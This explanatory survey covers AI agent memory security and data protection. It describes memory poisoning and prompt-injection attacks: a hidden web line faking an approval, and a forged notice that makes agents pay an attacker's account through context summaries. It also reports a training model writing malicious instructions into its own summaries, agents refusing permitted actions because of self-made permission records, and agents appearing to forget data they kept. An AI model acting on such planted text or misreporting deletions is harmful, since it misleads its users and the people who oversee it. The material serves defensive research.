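The memory design in *SAFE-Mem* separates what a source may describe from what it may permit. In its worked example, Alice asks her assistant to summarize a review of password managers. A hidden line on the page states that her team has approved one of them, LockNest. An ordinary assistant saves this as Alice's preference and recommends LockNest three weeks later. *SAFE-Mem* accepts the page as a source for what the review contains, but not for what Alice's team decided. The supposed approval therefore never enters the assistant's context when Alice asks which product to buy.

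False permissions can also arise without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment that fed an agent's log of its own actions back into its history for three rounds. The model that wrote the memories created 171 records of permission based only on those log lines, compared with 4 in a control with neutral text. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but legitimate ones fell by 14.3 points, so unreliable records of permission can also stop an agent from doing what it is allowed to do.

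### Why the wording can't prove an approval

Some security tools work out what an agent may do from the user's request. If Ada asks the agent to pay a supplier, the tool permits one payment to that supplier and blocks everything else. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) shows how a summary can defeat this protection. When the context fills up, Claude Code and Codex replace earlier messages with a summary and put it where the user's message normally goes. This happened in all 1,108 automatic summaries the researchers recorded. A security tool that reads that position then treats the model's words as the user's.

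In one test, a user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice and listed a different account in it. After the program had summarized the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed one. In a follow-up with 80 sessions, the agent paid the attacker in 33 when it relied on the summary's permissions. OpenAI has also reported that a model in training wrote malicious instructions into its own summaries.

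Fei and colleagues proved a limit on what any checker can achieve if it sees only text and no reliable record of who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the checker allows an action based on a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it allows one based on a forgery. Then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

$P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text that the checker reads in the two cases. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how different they are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.2 and the checker accepts 95% of legitimate approvals, it must accept at least 75% of forged ones. A better model can detect subtler differences, but if an attacker can perfectly imitate the way the firm records approvals, any checker will accept forged and legitimate approvals equally often.

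The solution is to give the security tool only the user's original messages, with a cryptographic code that shows they are authentic, complete and in order, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked sessions, this reduced successful attacks from 7 to none and raised the number of user tasks the agent completed from 9 to 13. The method protects what the user has stated, but if the user tells the agent to pay whichever account the notice lists, the tool still can't tell an honest notice from a forged one unless it can authenticate the notice's sender.

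### Authority fixed by origin

An integrity label records how far the system trusts an item's source and limits what the item may influence, while a confidentiality label limits who may read it. The main rule for integrity labels, the Biba principle, is that a derived memory gets no more trust than its least trusted source, which is similar to the limit Xu and colleagues set for claims. A summary that combines a billing record with Vale's email is therefore no more trustworthy than the email, however official it sounds.

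*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, June 2026) applies this rule to stored memories. Its system, TMA-NM, sets an item's authority when the agent saves it. Text from the user or a trusted tool may support an action, the agent's own notes may only provide information, and outside content has no authority to cause an action. An item's authority depends on the channel through which its content arrived, and later rewriting can't raise it.

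Louck calls the removal of an untrusted origin "laundering" and describes three ways it can happen. The agent may summarize Vale's email in its own words, which makes the claim look like the agent's conclusion. A trusted tool may repeat the claim, for example when the support system returns the text of Vale's ticket. Or an attacker may plant several copies of the claim that seem to confirm one another. TMA-NM counts a tool's output as untrusted if its input was, and it ignores agreement between untrusted sources.

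An agent can still act on remembered information from an outside source, but only after something other than the memory confirms it. The system requires confirmation from at least two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a bank, or a new authorization from the user. The authorization covers one tool, recipient and amount, and works only once. If the agent remembers a new account number for Vale, Ada can approve a $200 refund to that account, but the agent can't use her approval for a second payment.

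Louck proved three results in a formal model of memory. Laundering can defeat defenses that judge an item by its content or by a traceable link that rewriting can break. Recording an item's origin when it is written is necessary, and is sufficient when combined with the rules for confirmation. A program verified these results by checking every possible state of a small model with three memory items, at most two sessions and two required confirmations. Louck also argues that the safety result holds for memories of any size, but a program has checked only part of that argument.

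The guarantee depends on correct origin labels. If someone takes over the billing system, the agent will trust false billing data, and only the requirement for a second source may limit the damage. TMA-NM also doesn't restrict answers, so a planted claim that Vale is unreliable could still influence the advice Ben gets, as long as no payment or similar action follows from it. The study doesn't cover memory shared between agents, so its proof doesn't apply to the firm's store.

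In tests with eight models, laundered memories caused the attacker's action in 68% of attempts without a defense and 47% with a defense that traced links between memories in the style of MemLineage. TMA-NM stopped every attempt. Louck wrote the simplified versions of the competing defenses used in the tests, so the original systems may perform differently.

TMA-NM allowed the same confirmed, legitimate actions as the unprotected agent. When legitimate information came from outside and was unconfirmed, the system always stopped and asked the user. How often a firm's staff must approve actions therefore depends on how often two independent sources are available. There usually won't be two for a new supplier known only from an email, so someone in finance will have to approve each payment based on that email.

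### What PerMIT proves

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) treats less data as trusted than Louck does. Only text the user typed and values someone has confirmed count as trusted, so even a figure from the firm's own billing database starts out untrusted.

The model that plans and acts never reads untrusted memory directly. A second model, which has no tools, searches that memory and returns a reference that doesn't reveal the contents. Before the first model can read the contents or use them in a sensitive action, a confirmation screen shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A person or another model then accepts or rejects the value.

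The system has two guarantees. Action Integrity means that every value in a sensitive action, such as an account number in a payment, is one that the user typed or that someone confirmed for that particular tool. Reasoning Integrity limits how hidden memories can influence the agent at all:

$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \implies \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1) = \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2)$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are two runs with the same starting point, user inputs and random choices, but possibly different untrusted memories. $\mathrm{DT}$ is everything the system displays for confirmation, together with the decisions, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is what the agent does. If the displays and decisions are the same in both runs, so is the agent's behavior. A planted note can therefore affect the agent only through something a reviewer had the chance to see.

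The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked proofs of both guarantees for a single user and interactions of any length. The proofs assume that the system labels sources correctly, that nobody can alter stored items, that the screen shows values accurately and that every confirmation is correct. The guarantees therefore don't prevent a payment to the attacker if Ada approves a planted account number without reading it.

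A confirmation in PerMIT is also broader than one in TMA-NM. It approves a value for use with a tool, regardless of the purpose, the time or the other values in the same action. Suppose Ada confirms Vale's account for a $200 refund and later confirms $20,000 for a payment to someone else. Under PerMIT's rule, the agent could then pay Vale $20,000 without asking again, because Ada has approved both values for the payment tool. This reduces the number of confirmations, but the payment system would still need to check the whole transaction itself.

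To measure how much PerMIT reduces usefulness, Jiang and colleagues ran a benchmark called Trojan Hippo with four models. They scored seven abilities and took the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. The table compares PerMIT with ordinary, undefended search over stored text.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, no defense | 82 | 67 | 54 | 99 |
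| PerMIT, always correct decisions | 96 | 91 | 90 | 86 |
| PerMIT, the same model decides | 90 | 87 | 89 | 79 |
| PerMIT, a small model (Qwen-3.5-4B) decides | 77 | 78 | 50 | 80 |

GPT-5.4 scored 13 to 20 points lower with PerMIT. The other models mostly did better with it, probably because its reading model searches memory more thoroughly than the ordinary search does. No attack succeeded when models made the decisions, but the benchmark was a weak test of whether reviewers make good decisions, because at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the screen accepted everything. All the published attack success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on few trials.

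### Sharing confirmations between users

PerMIT also pools users' decisions. Each confirmation counts as one endorsement of an exact piece of content for a particular tool. Once enough users have endorsed an item, others can use it without confirming it themselves. A qualifying rejection stops the item from gaining this exemption, and the next users who need it decide as a panel whether to keep it.

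This works if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose an item needs ten endorsements and an attacker controls three accounts. For the item to pass, seven honest reviewers must miss the problem. If each catches it half the time, the chance that all seven miss it is $0.5^7$, or 0.8%, not counting the panel. But if all seven use the same model, and that model tends to miss this kind of problem, they may all miss it. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, correlated mistakes raised the risk.

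They also had communities of up to 90 agents build a shared knowledge base for telephone support. None of the 12 planted entries collected enough endorsements, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as one in four. New agents that used the knowledge scored higher by an average of 13.6 points when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.2 points on Kimi K2.5, across four community sizes. Agents running on GLM-5 had no clear gain.

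This method suits general advice on fixing a telephone connection because many agents can test the advice. But few people can check Vale's account number, and the firm shouldn't show it to ten reviewers just to collect endorsements. The firm is better off requiring confirmation of such facts from the one person or system responsible for them.

### Mistakes by trusted writers

Origin labels stop Vale from passing off a claim as Ada's decision, but they don't detect Ada's own mistakes. If she types an account number with two digits swapped, the number still has the highest level of trust and the payment satisfies both of PerMIT's guarantees. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in their system refers to origin and authorization, not factual correctness. MAP-Graph's check before an action has the same weakness because it also relies on how much the firm trusts the sources.

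A second source helps only if it could reveal an error in the first. Suppose someone in finance enters the wrong account number in the billing system, and the payment register copies it overnight. The two trusted systems then agree, and they satisfy a rule that requires two sources if the rule counts them as independent. To catch the error, the firm would have to check the number against a source that doesn't depend on that entry, such as the bank's record of the account holder's name.

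## Deleting a memory and everything made from it

Sometimes the firm has to withdraw a memory because it is wrong or because the person it describes wants it gone. Suppose Vale, a sole trader, learns of the note "Vale pays 60 days late" and asks the firm to delete it. By then, a nightly job has merged the note into a summary, the sales agent has copied it into its own store, and the finance agent has used it to refuse Vale credit. Deleting the original note would leave the summary, the copy and the refusal in place.

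### Five things called deletion

Products use the word "delete" for operations with very different results.

| Operation | What it guarantees | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the note from Ben | Ben's searches no longer return it | The note, for everyone else and on any path that skips the filter |
| Revoking access | The agents concerned can't load it in later calls | The stored text, and any context that already contains it |
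| Marking it outdated | Agents that check the mark use the newer fact | The old text, which a question may still bring up |
| Erasing the stored record | The live database no longer has that entry | Copies, summaries and often traces in the files |
| Removing its influence | No derived memory or trained model still depends on it | Other records that support the same conclusion |

Hiding, revoking or marking a memory leaves its text in storage. Ding and colleagues call this kind of forgetting "a retrieval edit, not an erasure". Liu's audience rule, for example, applies a revocation from the next model call onward but does not cover physical erasure.

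An agent may also agree to forget something and then do nothing. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six memory systems 135 requests to forget facts from long invented conversations. A system passed only if it stopped revealing the information, even under trick questions, while still remembering unrelated facts and learning similar new ones. No combination of system and model passed on more than 1.5% of the requests. Most of the systems had no way to turn a request into a deletion. One that simply searched stored messages saved the request as another message, so "Forget that Vale pays late" would give the firm a second record of the late payments.

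Other systems deleted too much. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the memory system LangMem answered only 20.0% of questions about unrelated facts correctly, partly because it had deleted some of those facts. Replacing a fact with a new one worked better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but none scored above 30.5% at keeping the old value from resurfacing when asked trick questions.

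### Where the note survives

To honor Vale's request in full, the firm has to check many places.

| Place | What it may contain | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store | The note and the nightly summary | Erase the note, then rebuild or suppress the summary |
| Sales agent's store | A copy with its own identifier | Find it through provenance links and erase it |
| Search indexes | Embeddings of the note and of its copies | Rebuild the indexes |
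| Caches | Recent search results | Clear them |
| Database files | Deleted rows that nothing has overwritten, and history tables | Compact the files and clear the history |
| Chats and logs | Prompts and answers that mention late payments | Erase them or apply a fixed retention period |
| Backups | All of the above, as of an earlier date | Let them expire, and repeat the deletion after any restore |
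| Exports | Spreadsheets, emails or a report to a credit insurer | Contact the people who received them |
| Trained models | Whatever they learned from saved sessions | Retrain or replace them |
| The credit decision | A refusal based on the note | Decide again without it |

Ordinary deletion often leaves data in the files. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored embeddings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles in ChromaDB, a database for similarity search, and deleted 500 of them. Searches no longer returned the deleted embeddings, but the index file still contained all 500. A trained model can partly turn embeddings back into text, and one recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies. An attacker would need the files or an old backup to do this.

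Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found similar traces in the memory system Mem0. They used its delete function on every memory that contained one of three planted secrets, and all three secrets remained in its files. Mem0's delete operation writes the text of the deleted memory into a history table.

Consumer assistants also keep the same information in several places. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) showed that removing a fact from Copilot's saved memories leaves it in the chat where the user first mentioned it. Deleting a single prompt in Gemini leaves the replies that drew on it in place.

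### What a derivation graph finds

If a summary of a deleted message survives, an agent can reveal the message's contents to anyone who asks. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, told an agent an invented secret, had the system copy its messages into a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the secret. The small model Qwen2.5-7B gave it in 68% of cases in one set of 200 and 64% in another. Matching agents that never received the secret never produced it. The summaries repeated messages word for word, so the test doesn't show how often a real summary would preserve a secret. In another test, only the parts of the secret remained, in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

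When the system rebuilt every summary that had used the deleted message, recovery fell to zero. To do that, it needed a derivation graph, which links each memory to the items it came from. Ohrimenko defines everything that depends on an item $m$ as

$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in \mathrm{context}(m')} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

where $\mathrm{context}(m')$ is everything the model read when it wrote $m'$. Starting from the note about Vale, the system finds the nightly summary and the sales agent's copy. It then finds any sales plan that the agent wrote after reading that copy.

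Searching for similar text is a poor substitute for following the links from a memory to everything made from it. In a test with 20 invented people, Ohrimenko compared such a search with DeLLM, which follows the links. To forget as reliably as DeLLM, the search had to delete so much that the model could answer only 25.8% of the questions about facts it should have kept.

Ameur and colleagues built a system, Linera, that can make derived memories unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts every memory and computes the key of a derived memory $d$ from the keys of its $n$ sources:

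$$k_d = \mathrm{KDF}(k_1, \ldots, k_n, r_d)$$

Here $r_d$ is a secret value for that memory, and $\mathrm{KDF}$ is a function whose result nobody can feasibly compute without all the inputs. Decrypting the summary about Vale therefore requires the keys of both the billing note and the support ticket. Once the firm destroys the means of computing the note's key, nobody can decrypt the summary, including the copy in last night's backup.

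To test this, they planted 71 secrets in long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write memories from those conversations. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and examined what an attacker with all the files and the current keys could learn. A secret counted as recovered even if the attacker could see only what it was about, such as a door code.

| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
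|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| Linked keys, counting the three most similar items as sources | 13 |
| Linked keys, counting everything in the context as a source | 0 |

Counting everything as a source also erases many harmless memories. If a memory draws on $f$ messages and the firm deletes a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory's chance of surviving is about $(1-p)^f$. When the firm deletes 1% of its messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 180 has a 16% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories when the model summarized whole sessions with the help of earlier summaries. It erased 3.8% when the model took notes on four messages at a time, and these notes also led to better answers. A firm that expects deletion requests should have its agents write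 memories from short passages.

### What the graph misses

A derivation graph contains only the steps that the system recorded. If an employee pastes the note into an email, or a tool reads memory through a path that isn't logged, the system can't trace the note any further. Linera can't delete copies that left its store before the request, so the sales agent's store would have to use the same graph and keys for its copies to be deleted too.

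Other records may support the same conclusion without any link to the deleted note. For example, a ticket might record that Vale received an invoice in March, and someone might write in a chat in May that the payment has just arrived. Together, these records show that Vale paid late.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested this kind of deletion with 456 invented secrets, five memory designs and four models. After they deleted the statement of each secret and everything derived from it, a model given the remaining evidence directly could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. After a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% were still recoverable. Three well-chosen deletions would have been enough for the average secret, but the search for candidates found only about half of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations to contain such evidence, so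 the results don't show how common it is in practice.

The agents' answers made the deletions look more successful than they were. After the ten extra deletions, agents that relied on their usual search revealed only 4% to 33% of the secrets. The rest of the recoverable evidence was still in storage, where a different question might retrieve it. An agent's failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that the firm has deleted a fact.

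### Rebuilding a summary or suppressing it

The nightly summary reads "Vale, a late payer, wants a refund for a damaged delivery." Suppressing it takes effect at once and requires no model, but Ben loses a useful summary of the complaint. The firm could instead have a model write a new summary from the support ticket alone. The model's input must not include the old summary, or the model may copy the mention of late payments into the new one.

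*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by first withdrawing every affected memory, then returning only rebuilt versions that pass a check. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected memories in use after a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool. But after a deletion, MEMOREPAIR could restore at most 24.6% of the candidates for rebuilding on one benchmark and 5.5% on another, because many needed the deleted source as input. After a correction, which supplies a replacement source, the limits were 48.8% and 35.6%.

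Ameur and colleagues had better results with conversations, where most of the original messages survive a deletion. Their agent scored 27.8 out of 100 for answers that matched the correct wording. Deleting 1% of the messages and everything derived from them reduced the score to 13.8. Re-summarizing the affected sessions took 19 minutes and restored the score to 27.9.

The firm should therefore suppress first, then rebuild the summaries people need. It can't rebuild a summary whose point was the link between the late payment and the damaged delivery, because the ticket alone doesn't support that link.

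### Memory deletion and machine unlearning

Deleting text from a store doesn't change a model that the firm has already trained on its agents' sessions. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model's weights. The exact method is to retrain the model, or parts of it, without those examples, which takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute adjust the weights by an estimate of what the examples contributed, but Ohrimenko notes that people may still be able to extract the data afterwards.

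The firm can check a memory store item by item, but testers mostly have to check a trained model by asking it questions. *MemLeak* (2026) cites research showing that supposedly unlearned facts return when testers rephrase their questions. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes deleting information from memory and model weights together, and warns that simply deleting every derived item can destroy memories that others share. The firm can avoid having to remove notes about customers from a model by not training models on them.

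### The right to erasure

If the firm is subject to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Vale's request may have legal force. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies mainly when the organization no longer needs the data, relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn, used the data unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after the person objects. Article 12 gives the firm one month to tell Vale what it has done, with up to two more months for complex requests.

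Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. That includes the nightly summary and another agent's inference that Vale is a credit risk, even though Vale supplied neither.

The right has exceptions. An organization may keep data it needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It may also keep data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics if erasure would seriously impair that work. Tax law usually requires the firm to keep the two invoices for some years, but it probably doesn't require a five-word description of them in a shared store. If Vale sues over the refused credit, the firm may need the note to defend its decision. It should then keep the note in the case file, where agents can't retrieve it, because the exception covers only what the claim requires.

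Deleting the note stops agents from repeating a misleading sentence to people who can't see the invoices. Anyone allowed to open the invoices can still work out that Vale paid late, so the firm doesn't lose that knowledge.

Article 19 requires the firm to tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Vale asks, the firm must also name the recipients. If the firm has made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other organizations that use the data. A derivation graph that covers only the firm's own systems won't identify the credit insurer that received the note in a report, so the firm also needs a record of what it sent to whom.

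### Audit records that outlast the memory

To explain why an agent refused Vale credit, or to prove that it deleted the note, the firm needs records of what its agents read and did. But more complete records preserve more of Vale's data. A log that accepts only additions, like MemLineage's, keeps entries about a deleted item by design. The firm can reduce this conflict in several ways, all with drawbacks.

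A log entry can identify an item without repeating its text, as in "The finance agent read item 4711 and refused credit." However, once the item is deleted, nobody can judge whether the refusal was fair. Records without text can also reveal information about deleted items. Linera leaves its graph readable, so an observer can see that a deleted item existed and how many memories drew on it.

Replacing Vale's name with a pseudonym, and storing the list of pseudonyms elsewhere, limits what a casual reader learns. The GDPR still treats such records as personal data while the firm can link them back to Vale, and details such as the damaged delivery may identify Vale anyway. A plain hash of a name is a poor pseudonym because the name is too easy to guess. A keyed hash avoids this because nobody can compute it without a secret key. To stop agents from saving a deleted secret again, Saleh and colleagues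 store a keyed hash of the secret and reject any new entry that matches it exactly. A small change in wording defeats the check, and the firm has to keep a trace of something it promised to erase.

The firm can also set separate retention periods, deleting the note at once but keeping the log entry in a restricted archive until the deadline for a legal challenge has passed. Vale's data then exist for longer, and the firm must be able to justify each period. A vague possibility of a lawsuit is not enough, because it would justify keeping almost anything. Backups need their own retention period, and the firm needs a list of deleted identifiers so that it can repeat recent deletions after restoring a backup.

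Finally, the firm can encrypt each log entry and later erase it by destroying its key. The log doesn't change, so hashes of the encrypted entries still match. The method also works on backups that the firm can't edit. Ameur and colleagues argue that this lets an operator show that no key can open the deleted memory, which they consider stronger than a deletion receipt. But proving that no copy of a key exists is difficult in practice. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave it recoverable from the file, and they recommend keeping keys in protected hardware. The method also fails if a backup includes the keys.

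The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so the firm would also need regulators and courts to accept that unreadable data count as erased. Destroying the key would leave auditors with no more information than deleting the entry's text would. They could still use the log to prove that an agent recorded something at a certain time, but nobody could find out what it was.

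## Responsibility for personal data and moving memories between assistants

Vale's deletion request has to reach someone obliged to act on it. The finance agent wrote the note, a vendor's memory service stores it, and a credit insurer may have read it. Under the GDPR, most duties fall on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use personal data. Joint controllers make those decisions together, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The agent is none of these. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, writes that organizations may try to blame an agent for errors, but that agents are not legal entities and the organizations remain responsible.

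### Who answers for a shared memory

The firm is the controller of the note because it chose to have its agents keep records about customers. Ada acts for the firm when she asks for a forecast, so she doesn't become a controller. The roles of outside companies depend on what they do with the data. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suggests starting with the role the company would have if a person did the same work without an agent. For the firm's store, the roles are roughly as follows.

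| Party | What it does with the store | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Decides that agents keep notes on customers | Controller |
| A memory service | Stores and searches the notes on the firm's instructions | Processor |
| The same service | Trains its own model on the notes | Controller for the training |
| An outside support company | Its agent reads the notes to answer the firm's customers | Processor |
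| A credit insurer | Its agent reads the notes to price its own policies | Separate controller |
| The firm and a partner | Together set up a store of late payers for both to use | Joint controllers |

Joint controllers must agree on who is responsible for what, but Vale can exercise rights against either of them, whatever they have agreed. If the insurer is a separate controller, Vale has to exercise rights against the insurer for the insurer's copy, although the firm must tell the insurer about any erasure.

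A memory service is harder to classify as a processor or controller than ordinary storage. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, a processor may choose technical details, but the controller must decide which data to use, about whom, for how long and who may see them. In many memory products, the vendor's model selects what to save and the vendor's defaults determine when it expires. The firm should therefore make those choices itself, in the settings and the contract. Otherwise, the vendor may act partly as a controller without either side intending it.

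Roles can also change during a task, a difficulty in the AEPD's guidance that the law firm Pearl Cohen highlights. If the insurer's agent reads the note about Vale to answer a question from the firm, then saves it in the insurer's own memory for later pricing decisions, the insurer has begun to use the data for its own purpose. The AEPD expects controllers to document such data flows and identify the role of every company involved. For a shared store, that means recording which outside agents can read it and whether they may save what they read.

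The AEPD document is guidance for organizations. The ICO's report, published in January 2026, has less weight because it is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

### One memory, several purposes

Purpose limitation means that an organization collects personal data for specific purposes and doesn't later use it in ways incompatible with them. The finance agent read Vale's invoices to prepare a cash forecast. Using the result to refuse Vale credit serves a different but related purpose, which the firm may be able to justify. Using it to decide how generously support staff treat Vale's complaint would be much harder to justify.

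This principle conflicts with the usual reason for building a shared memory store, which is to save information before anyone knows who will need it. The ICO warns against describing purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do, and against giving agents information just because it might be useful later.

The AEPD describes two extremes for organizing memory. One is a single repository from which the agent can retrieve anything. The other divides memory by activity, then by case, then by user, with only the organization's general policies available everywhere. A firm can choose something in between, but the AEPD wants at least the memory for different activities kept separate, so that a password supplied for one task doesn't appear in another.

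Using personal data from old cases needs its own justification. If the support agent handles Vale's complaint by recalling how it settled a similar one from another customer last year, it is using that customer's personal data as well. The AEPD asks organizations to consider whether the agent needs personal data from past customers. Often it needs only the lesson, such as "offer a replacement before a refund", and the firm can delete the customer's details.

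### Inferences and errors

If the finance agent writes that Vale is "probably short of cash", the firm has created new personal data and must be able to defend it.

British law, as quoted by the ICO, defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". "Vale pays 60 days late" could therefore be inaccurate even though both payments were late, because omitting the dispute could make it misleading. Vale may prefer to have the note corrected rather than deleted, since a note that mentions the damaged delivery could help with the next credit application.

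To show how such errors persist, the ICO describes a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. Once the agent has drawn further conclusions from many sources, the company may struggle to find the original error and everything that followed from it. The derivation graphs that firms need for deletion would also help them make corrections.

Some inferences carry stricter duties. Suppose a support ticket mentions that Vale's bookkeeper has been in hospital, and an agent concludes that payments are late because the bookkeeper is ill. The GDPR treats health data as a special category, which an organization may use only if it meets one of a short list of conditions. The ICO points out that an agent can infer such data even when its task has nothing to do with health, and suggests technical limits on what it may infer.

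### People who never used the system

Vale's bookkeeper has never spoken to the firm's agents and has no reason to think they hold anything about the illness. The ICO calls this "invisible processing", because people can't exercise their rights over data they don't know exist. An organization that gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a reasonable period, which the GDPR caps at one month. There are exceptions, such as when informing people would take disproportionate effort. Notifying everyone an agent has ever made a note about would be impractical, so it is better to stop agents from saving details about bystanders.

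If the bookkeeper asks for a copy of the data, the firm has to find it. A search for the bookkeeper's name will miss a summary that says only "Vale's bookkeeper". The AEPD says that memory systems must be designed from the start to support access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection, and recommends that organizations be able to catalog and search their contents. It also notes that activity logs hold personal data, and that an access request could extend to the prompts employees typed. Ada told the finance agent that she suspects Vale of lying. That remark is information about Vale, and Vale might get to read it, although the firm may withhold parts to protect other people's rights.

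The same logs hold information about Ada and Ben, and the AEPD warns that such logs can turn into excessive surveillance of staff. It suggests, among other measures, that shared components, such as an outside language model, record only the origin and type of each request. The firm would keep the content in a separate log for each activity.

### How Claude and Gemini import memories

Moving from one assistant to another shows how well these duties and labels carry over in practice. In March 2026, Anthropic and Google both introduced tools for importing memories from competitors' assistants. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* describes two steps. First, the user copies a ready-made prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it has stored and learned about them. The user then pastes the answer into Claude's memory settings, and Claude extracts what it considers key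 information and saves it as separate entries.

According to Anthropic's help page *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the tool now works on every plan from free to enterprise, on the web and in the desktop app. The page mentions no regional limits. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. A user who wants to leave Claude can copy its memories to a file, either from the memory settings or by asking Claude to write them out word for word.

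In *Claude Import Memory Is Just a Prompt, Not a Migration*, the software engineer Jimenez (2026) objects that the mechanism could have existed in 2023. That is fair as a description of the technology, but copying and pasting doesn't depend on the old provider's cooperation and works with any assistant that answers questions.

*Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced Google's tool for Gemini on March 26. The tool offers a similar prompt, but users can also download their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload the archive, then see and continue their old conversations in Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* limits uploads to five files a day, each up to 5 GB, and says an import may take up to a day. The tool is only for adults with personal accounts, so Ada couldn't use it from her work account.

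At launch, Google excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced a gradual British rollout of both import routes, starting on April 29. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported the same for Europe. Google's undated help page contradicts both by listing all three regions as excluded, but it may be out of date.

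Imported chats also come under the new provider's terms. Google saves them in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. It can therefore train on a conversation in which the user told another company's assistant about a friend's divorce.

### What gets lost on the way

Google and Anthropic ask for different things in their prompts. 9to5Google's *Gemini now lets you import chats and memory from other AI apps* reproduces Google's prompt in full, and Anthropic publishes its own.

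| Information | Claude's prompt | Gemini's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Every entry, without summarizing | A summary in five categories |
| Date | When the assistant saved the entry, if available | A date for the evidence |
| Source | Not requested | A quotation from the user that supports the entry, if possible |
| Stated or inferred | The user's own words where possible, but no label | No label, though a missing quotation is a hint |
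| Who may read it | Not requested | Not requested |

Suppose Ada's old assistant holds three memories. Ada once typed that forecasts should fit on one page. The assistant guessed that she wants to leave her job, because she asked twice about notice periods. It also noted Vale's late payments from invoices she had uploaded. When Ada pastes these memories into a new assistant, they may become "Ada likes one-page forecasts", "Ada is looking for a new job" and "Vale pays 60 days late". All three then look like facts that Ada supplied.

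Google's request for quotations makes this less likely, since the guess about Ada's job would have only her questions to support it. But the old assistant's model writes the quotations, and it may misquote her or pick a sentence that doesn't support the entry. At least two models handle every memory, one writing the list and the other turning it into entries, and Zhan and colleagues found that models often drop the source of a claim in a single rewrite. A chat archive is better evidence because someone could check an entry against the original messages, but the archive also carries over far more information about other people.

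Permissions are hard to move even with a better format. *MemOS* (2025), a design for managing AI memory, exports items together with permission data, redacted fields and access logs. However, a provider can't enforce a label such as "finance staff only" if it doesn't know who works in the firm's finance department. The receiving system should keep such an item private until someone with authority over the original decides who may read it. It should also treat any instructions in the imported text as untrusted.

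Moving memories can also break search. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports a 40% miss rate for a simple search system that moved from one embedding model to another, and worse results when the index mixed embeddings from both. The usual safeguard is to keep the raw history and rebuild the memory from it. In the study, rebuilding restored performance after a move in one direction between two setups but not in the other.

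### The right to portability

As *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) sets out, Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a controller in a "structured, commonly used, and machine-readable format" and to pass it to another controller without hindrance. The first controller must send the data directly to the second where this is technically feasible. The right applies only if the controller processes the data by automated means and relies on the person's consent or on a contract with them.

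The import tools don't quite amount to this. An assistant's written answer may be incomplete and has no fixed format. Chat archives come closer, but the user still has to move them from one company to the other. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a nonprofit that works with technology companies on moving personal data, says in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that direct transfers remain rare. DTI doubts that technical difficulty can still excuse this.

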